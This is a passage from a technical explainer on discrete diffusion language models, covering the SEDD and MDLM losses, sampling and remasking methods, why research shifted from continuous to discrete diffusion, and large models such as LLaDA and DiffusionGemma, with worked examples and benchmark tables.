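On the One Billion Word dataset, Austin and colleagues' masked model had a perplexity of 76.9 and their uniform-state model 137.9, compared with 43.6 for their autoregressive model. They also tried replacing tokens with others that have similar embeddings, so that "cat" would turn into "dog" more often than into "sat". To their surprise, this did worse than the uniform-state model's random replacement, with a perplexity of 149.5. Cutting the masked model's steps from 1,000 to 64 raised its perplexity only to 83.6.

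### SEDD learned ratios of probabilities

In October 2023, Lou, Meng and Ermon (2023), in *Discrete Diffusion Modeling by Estimating the Ratios of the Data Distribution*, introduced SEDD. Its network does not predict the clean token. For each position and each token, it estimates how much more or less probable the noisy passage would be with that token in that position:

ratio = p(passage with the new token) / p(passage as it is)

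These ratios are enough to run the corruption backwards. The rate of each change in the reverse process is the ratio times the rate of the opposite change in the forward process. Lou and colleagues argued that ratios are easier to learn than a probability distribution because they must be positive but need not sum to one.

Earlier attempts to learn such ratios used squared error, which does too little to keep the estimates positive. SEDD's loss, called score entropy, compares an estimate s with the true ratio r like this:

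s − r × log s + r × (log r − 1)

The loss is zero when the estimate s equals the true ratio r, and it grows without limit as s approaches zero. If the true ratio is 0.25, an estimate of 0.50 gives a loss of 0.08 and an estimate of 0.01 gives a loss of 0.56, whereas squared error would be about 0.06 for both. The true ratio is unknown during training, so Lou and colleagues used one they could calculate from the clean text instead, and proved that the network still learns the true ratio on average.

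SEDD more than halved D3PM's perplexity on One Billion Word, to 32.8 with masks and 40.3 with random replacements. The autoregressive model in the same paper scored 32.0, so SEDD with masks looked almost as good. But Sahoo and colleagues later trained an autoregressive model of about SEDD's size that scored 22.3 on the same dataset, so SEDD was probably further behind than it seemed.

Another doubtful result from Lou and colleagues is that SEDD's samples had a generative perplexity six to eight times lower than GPT-2's. *Remasking Discrete Diffusion Models with Inference-Time Scaling* (Wang, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) points out that SEDD and MDLM originally sampled with 32-bit numbers, whose rounding errors make the text much less varied and so lower its generative perplexity.

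With masks, SEDD's ratios turned out to be ordinary token probabilities on a different scale. Shi, Han and colleagues, in *Simplified and Generalized Masked Diffusion for Discrete Data*, proved in 2024 that for a masked position

ratio for a token = α / (1 − α) × probability of that token

where α is again the share of tokens that are visible. With one third visible, the factor is one half, so probabilities of 0.50, 0.40 and 0.10 become ratios of 0.25, 0.20 and 0.05. They have to sum to 0.5, but nothing in SEDD's network ensures this. Shi and colleagues used a softmax, which does, and found that training became more stable and the results improved. For masked models, the freedom that Lou and colleagues had seen as an advantage was apparently a drawback.

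### From the likelihood bound to a fill-in-the-blanks loss

Shi and colleagues, who built MD4, and Sahoo and colleagues, who built MDLM, independently derived the same short formula for the likelihood bound. The derivation is easiest with a linear schedule, in which each token is masked with probability t at time t, so the text is clean at t = 0 and all masks at t = 1.

1. Take a position that holds a mask at time t, and go back a small step to t − Δ. If we knew the original token, the correct reverse process would reveal it in this step with probability Δ/t. For example, going from 0.5 to 0.4 reveals a fifth of the masks.
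2. The model reveals positions at the same rate, but it draws the token from its softmax. If p is the probability it gives the right token, it reveals that token with probability (Δ/t) × p.
3. The bound charges the model for the difference between the two processes. The charge is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, weighted by how often the event occurs: (Δ/t) × log(1/p), or (Δ/t) × (−log p). If the position stays masked, the two processes agree and the charge is zero. It is also zero at visible positions, which both processes copy.
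4. Add the charges for all masked positions and all steps. As Δ shrinks towards zero, the sum over steps becomes an average over t:

loss = average over t of [ (1/t) × sum over masked positions of −log p(right token) ]

The sum in brackets is the usual cross-entropy, restricted to the masked positions. The weight 1/t corrects for the number of masks. At t = 0.1, only about a tenth of the tokens contribute to the sum, and dividing by 0.1 brings it back to the scale of the whole passage. LLaDA trains with exactly this loss. BERT, a text-analysis model from 2018, also learned by filling in blanks, but it masked a fixed share of the tokens, so its loss is not a bound on the likelihood of a text.

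The derivation relies on two properties that MDLM builds into the denoiser. The denoiser never predicts a mask as the original token, because the mask's logit is set to minus infinity, and it copies visible tokens unchanged. D3PM's network had to learn both properties from data. Sahoo and colleagues found that building in each one improved the likelihood bound.

A different schedule would change the weight but not the total loss. If the schedule passes quickly through some range of masking levels, the weight there rises to compensate. The schedule only affects how noisy the training estimates are.

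### The loss for a four-token sentence

Take the sentence "the cat sat down", and suppose that at t = 0.5 the corruption happens to mask two of its tokens, leaving "the □ sat □". The denoiser gives "cat" a probability of 0.50 in the first blank and "down" a probability of 0.25 in the second. The loss for this example is

(1 / 0.5) × (−log 0.50 − log 0.25) = 2 × (0.69 + 1.39) = 4.16

or 1.04 per token. If the model did equally well on every other pattern of masks, its perplexity bound would be e to the power of 1.04, or about 2.8. The probabilities the denoiser gives at "the" and "sat" have no effect.

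The same two masks could also have come up at t = 0.25, where the weight is 4 and the loss 8.32. The loss is higher even though the denoiser's answers are no worse, which adds noise to the estimate. To avoid this, one can first choose the number of masks, with every number from one to the length of the text equally likely, and then choose their positions. The weight is then the length divided by the number of masks, so two masks in this text of length four always have a weight of 4/2 = 2. Both methods give the same average loss, but Nie and colleagues used the second to evaluate LLaDA because its estimates vary less.

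A masked model that fills one randomly chosen blank at a time is an autoregressive model that writes in a random order. Shi and colleagues explain that its loss is equivalent to the autoregressive loss averaged over all possible orders. The masked model has to predict each token from any subset of the others, whereas a left-to-right model only has to predict it from the tokens before it.

With this loss, MDLM reached a perplexity bound of 27.0 on One Billion Word, compared with 32.8 for SEDD after training on the same number of tokens. Ten times as much training lowered MDLM's bound to 23.0, while an autoregressive model reached 20.9. Engineering also contributed to these results. Sahoo and colleagues used a larger vocabulary than D3PM's 8,000 tokens and a more modern Transformer, and they report that such choices greatly improved even older methods that had seemed to perform badly.

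### Generating a passage

To write a text, the model starts with a row of masks. A prompt, if there is one, stays visible throughout. The model then repeats four steps:

1. Run the denoiser to get a probability for every token at every masked position.
2. Choose which masked positions to fill.
3. Draw a token for each chosen position from its probabilities.
4. Keep these tokens, and leave the other positions masked.

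Shi and colleagues show a sentence at several stages of a 1,000-step run. After 500 steps it contained "Mayor", "said" and "new plan" among many masks. By step 700 the mayor's surname, "Bowser", had appeared, along with "meetings", "Commissioner" and "Thursday". Her first name, "Muriel", came later, and the commissioner's name, "Busby", was among the last words to appear, well after the title "Commissioner".

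In the basic method, each mask has the same chance of being filled, so the number of new tokens varies from step to step. If a passage has 1,024 tokens and generation takes 1,024 steps, about 37% of the steps fill no masks. MDLM's denoiser takes the passage but not the time as input, so its output would be the same after such a step, and MDLM reuses the previous output instead of recomputing it. SEDD cannot do this because its ratios depend on the time.

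### Words drawn together can clash

As with "the cat ran" in the toy example, words drawn in the same step may not fit together. Suppose the denoiser has to complete "she flew to □ □", and that "New York" and "Los Angeles" are equally likely. The correct probabilities are then 0.5 each for "New" and "Los" in the first blank, and 0.5 each for "York" and "Angeles" in the second. If the model draws both words in the same step, it gets

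| | York | Angeles |
|---|---|---|
| New | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Los | 0.25 | 0.25 |

If "New York" and "Los Angeles" are equally likely and the model fills both blanks at once, drawing each word independently, it writes "New Angeles" or "Los York" half the time. More training would not help, because the denoiser's probabilities are already correct for each blank separately. If the model drew "New" first, the denoiser could then give "York" a probability close to 1.

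D3PM, SEDD, MDLM and MD4 all draw words independently within a step. For SEDD, Lou and colleagues derived the best possible update for perfectly learned ratios, but only among updates that change each token independently. The independence assumption becomes exact when the steps are infinitely small, since the model then never fills two blanks at once. But fast generation requires filling many at once. Writing 1,024 tokens in 128 steps, for example, means filling an average of eight per step. *DiLaDiff* (2026) blames this independence for diffusion models' failure to deliver on their promise of parallel generation.

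Drawing several words at once is not always risky, since words that are far apart often have little to do with each other. The risk is greater early on, when the passage contains few words that could determine the rest. Shi and colleagues therefore recommend a cosine schedule, which fills only 29% of the positions in the first half of the steps, instead of 50%. They first tested it on images, where it lowered FID, a standard error score, from 70 to 17 with the same 256 steps. They found that it also worked well for text.

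### Filling the most confident positions first

The model can also choose which positions to fill based on the probabilities of the denoiser's predictions. LLaDA predicts a token for every blank, keeps the predictions with the highest probabilities and masks the rest again. To go from eight blanks to four, it keeps the four most probable predictions.

In the earlier example, "the □ □", the denoiser's best guess for the middle word was "cat", with probability 0.50, and its best guess for the last word was "sat", with probability 0.60. A model that fills one blank at a time, starting with the most probable guess, would write "sat" first. If only cats sit in the training text, the denoiser can then rule out "dog" for the middle word.

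Confidence also indicates when it is fairly safe to fill several blanks at once. If the most likely word for each of two blanks has a probability of 0.95, and these probabilities are accurate, both words are correct at least 90% of the time, however strongly they depend on each other. Probabilities of 0.5, as in the two-city example, give no such guarantee.

Nie and colleagues acknowledge that the theory calls for a random choice. They compare filling by confidence to the common practice of making autoregressive models favour their more probable words. Other models choose by entropy, according to *Twist, Don't Tilt* (2026), which depends on how spread out the probabilities for a blank are, and not only on the highest one.

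### Remasking lets the model change its mind

Filling by confidence does not correct mistakes. Nie and colleagues call their method "low-confidence remasking", but it only masks predictions from the current step, before they become part of the passage. Neither LLaDA nor MDLM can change a word once it has been kept. If MDLM writes "Los York", it has to predict the remaining words with that error in place.

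Wang and colleagues addressed this with a sampler called ReMDM, which works on an already trained masked model. At each step, it turns every visible token back into a mask with a small probability σ. To keep the total number of masks on schedule, it fills the existing masks slightly faster. In the earlier example, where the visible share rises from one third to two thirds, MDLM fills each mask with probability 0.50. With σ = 0.1, ReMDM fills it with probability 0.55, and the visible share still comes to

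(1/3) × 0.9 + (2/3) × 0.55 = 2/3

If ReMDM happens to mask "York" in "Los York", the denoiser receives "Los □" and will probably predict "Angeles". The version of ReMDM that worked best for long runs first filled about 90% of the passage, then masked and redrew a few tokens at a time over many steps, and finally filled in the rest.

Wang and colleagues tested it on MDLM, using passages of 1,024 tokens, and scored the text with MAUVE. Their autoregressive model scored 0.760.

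| Sampler | 128 steps | 1,024 steps | 4,096 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| MDLM | 0.015 | 0.042 | 0.035 |
| MDLM with ReMDM | 0.057 | 0.403 | 0.656 |

Extra steps barely improved plain MDLM's score. At 4,096 steps it fills in most words one at a time, so conflicts between words drawn in the same step can hardly explain its low score. A more likely cause is that it sometimes draws a poor word, which it can't replace and has to build on. However, the autoregressive model can't replace words either, and it scored far higher.

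ReMDM's text was less varied than MDLM's, but about as varied as the autoregressive model's. Wang and colleagues chose MAUVE because remasking makes generative perplexity easy to manipulate. With bad settings, the model wrote "love love love" over and over and had a generative perplexity of 1.5, compared with 14.8 for real text. The benefit was much smaller on tasks with right answers. On an arithmetic puzzle, ReMDM raised LLaDA's success rate from 45.2% to 46.1%.

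Remasking at random wastes computation on words that were fine. One version of ReMDM is more likely to remask words that had a low probability when the model drew them, but these probabilities can be out of date. "York" may have had a high probability before "Los" appeared next to it. Running the denoiser again does not give a reliable new score, because training ignores its output at visible positions, as *Corrective Diffusion Language Models* (2025) notes. *Don't Settle Too Early* (2025) therefore trains a model, RemeDi, to output a confidence score for every token alongside its predictions. At each step, RemeDi masks the tokens with low scores, including ones it wrote many steps earlier.

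Another approach combines the two kinds of corruption from D3PM. *Discrete Diffusion in Large Language and Multimodal Models* (2025) describes models such as GIDD that train on both masks and random replacements. Because some visible words are wrong during training, the denoisers learn to replace words directly, without masking them first.

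## Why did research turn to discrete diffusion after 2023?

In a 2025 survey by Li and colleagues, a timeline of diffusion language models shifts from mostly continuous to mostly discrete. The survey's table of models, ordered roughly by date, shows the same change. Seven of the nine models from before 2024 are continuous, but only one of the next 22 is. The exception is TESS 2, which adapted an autoregressive model with 7 billion parameters to continuous diffusion.

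The timeline and the table don't cover every paper, and the timeline wrongly marks Plaid as discrete, as Dieleman points out in *Continuous diffusion language models*. He also mentions a steady stream of work on diffusion over higher-level representations, such as whole sentences. His word "extinction" is therefore a slight exaggeration, but research clearly did turn to discrete diffusion.

In August 2026, Dieleman suggested several possible causes. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, researchers cared less about elegance and more about matching autoregressive models, and discrete methods may have looked like the easier route because they resemble autoregression more closely. Plaid's 64-fold compute gap may also have made continuous methods look unpromising. Or discrete methods may have had more momentum by chance. Dieleman calls all of this "highly speculative". He is also not a neutral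 observer, since he had worked on continuous models and was disappointed by the shift. But parts of his account can be checked against the papers' dates, results and stated aims.

### Was masked diffusion more efficient?

In 2023, researchers judged language models largely by the perplexity they reached for a given amount of training compute. Dieleman argues that a method almost two orders of magnitude behind on that measure was hard to take seriously. The LLaDA paper by Nie and colleagues supports him, citing Plaid's 64-fold compute gap as the reason that scaling continuous models "remains a challenge". The paper attributes this figure to a model with a billion parameters, but it came from runs that used at most 1/250 of Plaid 1B's compute.

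Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2025) estimated the corresponding figure for masked models in *Scaling up Masked Diffusion Models on Text*, first posted in October 2024. They trained masked and autoregressive models of various sizes at five compute budgets, from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ operations, and estimated the best loss at each budget as Gulrajani and Hashimoto had done for Plaid. Both kinds of model had the same training text, vocabulary and Transformer settings, except that the masked models had an extra embedding for the mask and saw the words on both sides of a position. Both kinds improved at a similar rate as compute increased, but the masked models needed about 16 times as much compute to reach the same loss as the autoregressive models.

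Nie and colleagues mention Plaid's 64 "for reference" and did not rerun Plaid. Each figure compares a diffusion model with that experiment's own autoregressive model, and the experiments used different text, vocabularies and networks, so dividing 64 by 16 does not show that masked diffusion is four times as efficient as continuous diffusion. The experiments' compute ranges also barely overlap, because Plaid's ended at 10¹⁹. Both figures rest on likelihood bounds, and nobody knows whether the two bounds are equally loose.

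Small differences in loss also look large when expressed as a compute gap. In Gulrajani and Hashimoto's tests of Plaid, halving the compute raised the loss by about 3%, so a fourfold difference in compute corresponds to about 6% in loss. Removing Plaid's learned noise schedule raised the loss by 7%, so a single design choice could account for the whole difference between a 16-fold and a 64-fold gap. When Yang and colleagues updated Plaid's architecture to match modern discrete models in 2026, they measured a 20-fold gap.

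The 16-fold figure came a year after SEDD, too late to have started the turn to discrete diffusion. A more likely cause is a table in the SEDD paper, where Lou and colleagues compared small diffusion models on text collections they had not been trained on. The values are perplexity bounds, so lower is better.

| Text collection | SEDD with masks | SEDD with random tokens | Plaid | D3PM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
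| LAMBADA | 50.9 | 65.4 | 57.3 | 93.5 |
| WikiText2 | 41.8 | 50.3 | 51.8 | 77.3 |
| Penn Treebank | 114.2 | 140.1 | 142.6 | 200.8 |
| WikiText103 | 40.6 | 49.6 | 50.9 | 75.2 |
| One Billion Word | 79.3 | 101.4 | 91.1 | 138.9 |

With masks, SEDD beat Plaid on all five collections, by 11 to 20%. With random tokens, it was slightly better than Plaid on three and clearly worse on two. Random-token models have looser bounds, which may explain part of their weaker results. Still, the table supports masks more than discrete diffusion in general, and D3PM, also discrete, came last on all five collections.

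### Trouble with noise on embeddings

Discrete models avoid the trouble that continuous models had with rounding, collapsing embeddings and choosing noise levels. According to Dieleman, noise levels are hard to choose because the embeddings are usually long vectors that stand for separate categories, so the denoiser learns little outside a narrow range of noise levels.

By May 2023, CDCD and Plaid had remedies for all three problems, so the problems did not force researchers to abandon continuous diffusion. But together the remedies made training complicated. Lou and colleagues wrote that Plaid had begun to approach autoregressive likelihoods "with many surgical changes to the training paradigm", and they presented SEDD as doing better without such heuristics.

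Pynadath, Shi and Zhang (2026), in *CANDI*, argue that a deeper problem remained, which they call temporal dissonance. Their analysis represents each word by a one-hot vector, with a 1 in the word's own place and 0 everywhere else, and adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every entry. The noise does two kinds of damage:

- **Lost identity:** at least one wrong entry rises above the right one, so the largest entry no longer identifies the word.
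- **Lost rank:** the right entry falls behind a growing share of the wrong ones. On average this share is Φ(−1 / (σ√2)), where Φ(x) is the probability that a draw from a standard bell curve falls below x.

The size of the vocabulary does not appear in the second formula. But it matters a great deal for the first kind of damage, because every additional word is another chance for a wrong entry to come out on top. Their formulas give these values for a vocabulary of five words and one of 50,000:

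| Noise σ | Wrong entries above the right one | Identity lost, 5 words | Identity lost, 50,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.2% | 0.8% | 59% |
| 0.5 | 8% | 21% | 98% |
| 1 | 24% | 51% | 99.9% |

The two kinds of damage grow roughly together when the vocabulary has five words. With a vocabulary of 50,000, a noise level of 0.25 already hides the identity of most words, even though the right entry still ranks above 99.8% of the wrong ones.

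Pynadath and colleagues think continuous diffusion has trouble with large vocabularies because the denoiser has to learn two things, and no single noise level suits both. To learn that "York" often follows "New", it needs some words left clear. To learn how to move many noisy vectors together, it needs noise strong enough to make the task hard. A masked model avoids this problem because a chosen share of the words stays intact at every stage. Their model, CANDI, combines the two methods by leaving some positions clean and adding Gaussian noise to the rest.

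They tested the idea by training two plain continuous models, one on one-hot vectors and one on embeddings. On text8, where the model writes single characters and the vocabulary is tiny, both came fairly close to MDLM. On web text with a full vocabulary, the one-hot model was worse than MDLM by orders of magnitude, and the embedding model produced text with hardly any variety. An earlier result from Sahoo and colleagues fits this pattern. On DNA, which has only four letters, Plaid had a perplexity bound of 3.24, close to MDLM's 3.20. (The best autoregressive model scored 3.07.)

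But text8 and web text differ in more than vocabulary. The analysis also counts a word's identity as lost even if the right entry ranks second out of 50,000, and a denoiser that can see the neighbouring positions may still make good use of a near miss. Plaid 1B wrote fluent web text, so Gaussian noise does not always fail on a large vocabulary. Self-conditioning may partly explain this. Pynadath and colleagues suggest that it lets the model's earlier predictions stand in for the clean words it would otherwise lack.

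Temporal dissonance may help explain why many continuous models did badly. It can't have been anyone's reason for switching in 2023, because nobody had described it yet.

### Five requirements that neither family fully meets

*On the Role of Discreteness in Diffusion LLMs* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists five requirements for an ideal diffusion language model, three that come from diffusion and two from language.

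| Requirement | Continuous models | Discrete models |
|---|---|---|
| Corruption can increase by arbitrarily small amounts | yes | approximately, since each token changes in a jump |
| Training can produce the corrupted text for any noise level directly | yes | yes |
| Generation refines the text over many steps | yes | yes |
| The state consists of discrete symbols | no | yes |
| The model accounts for how words depend on each other | only implicitly, through the denoiser | only implicitly, through the denoiser |

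Each family fully meets three of the five criteria, so this analysis gives no general reason to prefer discrete models. Fixing one weakness can also create another. In Jin and colleagues' example, soft masks make the corruption more gradual by holding a mixture of candidate words instead of a blank. But the corrupted text then depends on the model's own predictions, so training needs an extra pass to produce it.

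Masked models have their own version of the noise-level problem. At the same nominal noise level, a mask between two visible words is often easy to fill, while a mask surrounded by other masks may be nearly impossible to fill. When Jin and colleagues gave LLaDA a question followed by 128 masks, its predictions were fairly definite just after the question, but farther away they drifted towards the most frequent tokens overall.

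### Familiar training and borrowed weights

Masked diffusion was easy to adopt for anyone who already trained language models. Its loss is so close to BERT's that Sahoo and colleagues could turn a trained BERT-style model into a text generator with less than 1% additional training data. The model's perplexity bound fell from 78 to 35, compared with 22 for an autoregressive model. Its average score on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, hardly changed (from 81.6 to 82.1). The network also needs few changes. Nie and colleagues used an almost ordinary Transformer and did not need to give it the noise level as an input.

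Researchers could also start from the weights of an existing autoregressive model, which saves much of the cost of training. According to Li and colleagues, DiffuLLaMA and Dream were both trained this way. These models came after the turn to discrete diffusion, so they can only help explain why it kept growing.

Neither advantage is unique to discrete models. CDCD used cross-entropy in 2022, and Dieleman says its design was based on the idea that language diffusion would spread more easily if it looked familiar to people who build language models. The CDCD paper presented the method as a version of BERT with Gaussian noise in place of masks, but the method did not catch on at the time. TESS 2 later showed that a continuous model can also start from autoregressive weights. If familiarity mattered, it was probably because masked diffusion added so little to the familiar parts. It had no embeddings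 to constrain, and its noise schedule did not affect the total loss.

### From control to matching autoregressive models

Diffusion-LM's main selling point in 2022 was control. The discrete papers that followed had other priorities:

- **SEDD:** Lou and colleagues complained that autoregressive models are slow and hard to control, and that earlier diffusion models could not compete on likelihood. They claimed improvements in likelihood, in the trade-off between speed and quality, and in control, by which they meant filling in text around a prompt at any position.
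- **MDLM:** Sahoo and colleagues mention planning, control and speed as possible benefits of diffusion. The problem they set out to solve was the gap in likelihood.
- **LLaDA:** Nie and colleagues asked whether the abilities of large language models, such as following instructions, really depend on writing one token after another. They describe their own work on guidance as preliminary.

This agrees with Dieleman's view that the aim shifted towards raw performance. Control remained a goal, but no longer the main one, and none of these papers tried to make a sentence fit a given parse tree as Diffusion-LM had.

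The new focus on likelihood probably contributed to the shift by changing which results mattered to researchers. For those who wanted to match autoregressive perplexity, SEDD's lead over Plaid was more relevant than Diffusion-LM's classifier-guided control. But this focus does not by itself explain the move to discrete diffusion, since Gulrajani and Hashimoto had already pursued likelihood in May 2023 with Plaid, a continuous model.

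### Momentum

The role of chance is hard to test, but discrete diffusion seems to have benefited from its own popularity. After SEDD, the leading discrete papers largely stopped testing continuous models on text. The only continuous model for which the MDLM paper reports perplexity on ordinary text is Diffusion-LM, with a bound of 118.6 on One Billion Word. The paper also includes a retrained Plaid, but only for DNA. The 2024 scaling study quoted Plaid's compute gap without measuring it again, and the LLaDA paper compared its model only with autoregressive ones. The belief that continuous models scaled badly therefore went largely untested.

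Discrete models also kept improving through ordinary engineering. When Sahoo and colleagues rebuilt D3PM with SEDD's Transformer design and other modern practices, it reached a perplexity bound of 28.5 on One Billion Word, already close to MDLM's 27.0. They wrote that better training recipes contributed most to the improvement.

Plaid had no comparable overhaul until 2026, so some of masked models' lead in 2024 and 2025 may have come from the attention researchers gave them. The lead was not only luck, though, because SEDD had given researchers a good reason to try masks first. The evidence fits a small early advantage that grew as each group built on the last one's work.

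### Were token probabilities a reason for the move?

Access to token probabilities looks like a by-product of the move to discrete diffusion. The SEDD, MDLM and LLaDA papers do not list transparency among their aims, and none proposes inspecting a model's probabilities during generation. SEDD comes closest, because Lou and colleagues argue that learning probability ratios makes their model easier to control, but they wanted that control to fill in missing text rather than to inspect the probabilities.

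CDCD and Plaid both computed a softmax over the vocabulary at every position, so researchers who wanted token probabilities in 2023 did not have to switch to masks. *Omni-Diffusion-Distill* (2026), a later paper on speeding up discrete models, calls predicting an explicit distribution at each position a key property of large discrete models, and describes the generator's distribution in continuous diffusion as implicit. This contrast would be too broad as a general statement about what denoisers output.

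Dieleman counts the ability to represent uncertainty about individual tokens among the strengths of continuous diffusion, and thought at the time that giving it up might be a mistake. But masking made the unfinished text readable, with words in some places and blanks in others.

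## Which discrete diffusion models reached large scale?

In February 2025, LLaDA scaled masked diffusion to 8 billion parameters, about the size of a small chat model at the time. By late 2026, the largest open discrete models had about 100 billion parameters, and the company Inception was selling access to its Mercury diffusion models. Google's DiffusionGemma is also discrete, but it starts from random tokens instead of masked ones.

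### LLaDA 8B

Nie and colleagues trained LLaDA, an 8-billion-parameter model, from scratch on 2.3 trillion tokens of web text, code and mathematics in several languages. Training took 130,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia H800 chips, which they describe as similar to the computation needed for an autoregressive model of the same size. They trained the model only once and did not tune its settings. To make a chat version, they fine-tuned it on 4.5 million pairs of prompts and responses, masking only the responses.

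The chat version of LLaDA can write its response in blocks from left to right, filling in the tokens it is most confident about first within each block. The user sets the total length in advance, and the model fills any unused space with end-of-text tokens. An autoregressive model can cache its computations for earlier tokens and reuse them. LLaDA can't do this because every position depends on every other one, so it recomputes the whole passage at each step.

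Nie and colleagues tested the two LLaMA models below under the same conditions as LLaDA, but copied the Qwen2.5 scores from published reports.

| Task | LLaDA 8B | LLaMA2 7B | LLaMA3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 2.3 trillion | 2 trillion | 15 trillion | 18 trillion |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 65.9 | 45.9 | 65.4 | 74.2 |
| Exam questions in Chinese (CMMLU) | 69.9 | 32.5 | 50.7 | – |
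| School arithmetic (GSM8K) | 70.7 | 14.3 | 53.1 | 85.4 |
| Choosing a plausible ending (HellaSwag) | 72.5 | 76.0 | 79.1 | 80.2 |
| Short programs (HumanEval) | 33.5 | 12.8 | 34.2 | 57.9 |

LLaDA was roughly level with LLaMA3 overall and well behind Qwen2.5. The large differences in arithmetic and Chinese scores are probably due more to the training text than to diffusion. Nie and colleagues also suspect that differences in data explain both LLaDA's strengths and its weaknesses.

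A fairer test was to train autoregressive models on LLaDA's data. Across six tasks, LLaDA kept up with these models as compute increased. It did better on MMLU and GSM8K and worse on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning. These results look much better for masked diffusion than the 16-fold compute gap in likelihood comparisons. But Nie and colleagues did not fit curves to the task results and lacked the resources to train an autoregressive model with as much compute as the final LLaDA.

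LLaDA's one clear advantage over much stronger models was in working backwards through a text. Given a line from a famous Chinese poem, it produced the previous line 42.4% of the time, compared with 34.3% for OpenAI's GPT-4o. It produced the next line only 48.8% of the time, compared with 82.7% for GPT-4o. LLaDA was trained to fill gaps anywhere in a text, which probably helped it to work backwards.

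### iLLaDA and larger masked models

In June 2026, Nie, Min and colleagues presented iLLaDA in *Improved Large Language Diffusion Models*. It has about as many parameters as LLaDA and uses the same masked loss, but they trained it on 12 trillion tokens, five times as many as LLaDA. They trained the chat version on 12 passes through 25 billion tokens of instructions, and it was still improving at the end. Unlike LLaDA, iLLaDA doesn't need a length set in advance, because it adds another block of masks whenever it finishes one without producing an end-of-text token.

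| | iLLaDA | LLaDA | Dream 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type | masked | masked | masked, from Qwen2.5 | autoregressive |
| Base model, average of eight tasks | 63.9 | 51.1 | 61.4 | 63.3 |
| Chat model, average of seven tasks | 67.1 | 54.5 | 60.2 | 77.1 |

iLLaDA's narrow lead over the base version of Qwen2.5 depends on whose scores one uses. The iLLaDA paper took its Qwen2.5 figures from the Dream paper. The scores that the LLaDA paper had listed for the same eight tasks average 69.6, which would put Qwen2.5 well ahead. Some of these came from easier test conditions, such as more worked examples in the prompt, so neither comparison is exact. The chat version of iLLaDA was clearly behind. Nie and colleagues attribute this largely to reinforcement learning (training on rewards for good answers), which Qwen2.5 had and iLLaDA did not.

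Nie and colleagues also replaced likelihood bounds with a different score for comparing answers to multiple-choice questions. They start with each candidate answer fully masked and reveal its tokens one at a time, always choosing the token to which the model gives the highest probability. The score is the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities. This raised accuracy by 0.6 to 2.3 points on three tests. But the order of revealing depends on the answer, so the probabilities implied by the scores of all possible answers need not add up to one. Nie and colleagues state that the score is not a likelihood estimate.

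In *LLaDA2.0*, Bie, Cao and colleagues (2025) scaled a discrete diffusion model to 100 billion parameters. *LLaDA MoE v2* (2026) describes a model trained from scratch on 23.5 trillion tokens. It has 30 billion parameters, of which about 3 billion are active for any one token. NVIDIA's Nemotron Diffusion models, which have up to 35 billion parameters, combine masked diffusion with autoregressive training, according to *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model* (2026).

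### A worse perplexity bound did not mean a worse model

Masked models were the usual choice for scaling partly because they had the best perplexity bounds of any discrete family. In February 2026, *Scaling Beyond Masked Diffusion Language Models* tested whether that was a good reason. The researchers compared an autoregressive model with three diffusion models:

- **MDLM**, the masked model described earlier.
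- **Duo**, a uniform-state model from 2025.
- **Eso-LM**, a masked model in which each token depends only on those revealed before it. This makes caching possible but weakens its predictions.

They first measured compute gaps at five budgets between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 10²⁰ operations, using the same text, vocabulary and basic network for all four. They then trained a 1.7-billion-parameter version of each on 2.1 trillion tokens and fine-tuned it on arithmetic problems.

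| Model | Compute gap | GSM8K after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive | 1 | 62.9 |
| MDLM | 14 | 58.8 |
| Duo | 23 | 65.8 |
| Eso-LM | 32 | 33.4 |

MDLM's gap was 16 when the researchers trained it on the exact likelihood bound, which confirms the earlier estimate. When they dropped the 1/t weight during training, the loss became less noisy and the gap fell to 14.

Duo had the worse gap of the two leading diffusion models, but it beat MDLM by 7 points on arithmetic and scored higher on four of six multiple-choice tests. Its 2.9-point lead over the autoregressive model on arithmetic is less convincing. The arithmetic test, GSM8K, has 1,319 questions, so a difference of that size could be due to chance, and the autoregressive model scored higher on all six multiple-choice tests, most by a wide margin. All the models wrote their arithmetic answers from left to right, one token at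 a time, so the result doesn't show that Duo benefited from revising tokens or writing several at once.

The researchers tested speed separately, by measuring how many tokens per second each model could produce at a given generative perplexity. The autoregressive model produced the best text but was the slowest. Duo was the best choice at 200 to 400 tokens per second and above 600, and Eso-LM was the best from 400 to 600. Both have worse perplexity bounds than MDLM, which was not the best choice at any speed.

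*Less Uniform Discrete Diffusion is More Powerful and Scalable* (2026) argues that the usual training losses for uniform-state models hinder scaling, as do samplers that treat all positions alike.

### How Google turned Gemma 4 into DiffusionGemma

DiffusionGemma, released on 10 June 2026, is a uniform-state model with 25.2 billion parameters, of which 3.8 billion are active for any one token. The DiffusionGemma team at Google DeepMind started from the trained weights of Gemma 4, an autoregressive model, and converted it to a diffusion model using less than a tenth as many tokens as Gemma 4's original training (*DiffusionGemma Technical Report*, 2026).

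The first stage trained the model to denoise. The team took blocks of 256 tokens from the training text, chose a noise level t between 0 and 1 for each block, and, with probability t, replaced each token with a random one. The model received the prompt and all earlier blocks uncorrupted and learned to predict the original block using a cross-entropy loss.

This loss covers all 256 positions, so DiffusionGemma learns to give meaningful probabilities at every position, not only at masked ones.

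After the first stage, the model wrote well only if it took many steps. In the second stage, it generated answers slowly and carefully, and the team trained it to earn higher rewards and to reach the same results in fewer steps. This raised the number of tokens per step from 5 to nearly 20 and its average score on two difficult tests by 10 points. Part of the speed comes from more sharply peaked probabilities, which let the model settle on words sooner. Its answers also became about half as long.

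To write a block, DiffusionGemma starts from 256 random tokens and repeats these steps:

1. Compute a softmax over the vocabulary at every position, and draw a token from each.
2. Rank the positions by entropy, from the most certain to the least.
3. Go down the list and keep each drawn token as long as the entropies of those above it add up to at most 0.1.
4. Replace all the other tokens with new random ones.

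Suppose a block has only four positions. In the first three, the most probable token has a probability of 0.995, 0.99 and 0.99, and one other token has the rest, so the entropies are about 0.03, 0.06 and 0.06. The fourth has the toy example's probabilities of 0.50 for "cat", 0.40 for "dog" and 0.10 for "the", which give an entropy of 0.94. The sampler keeps the first three tokens because the first two entropies add up to only 0.09. Adding the third takes the total above the limit of 0.1, so the sampler puts a random token in the fourth position.

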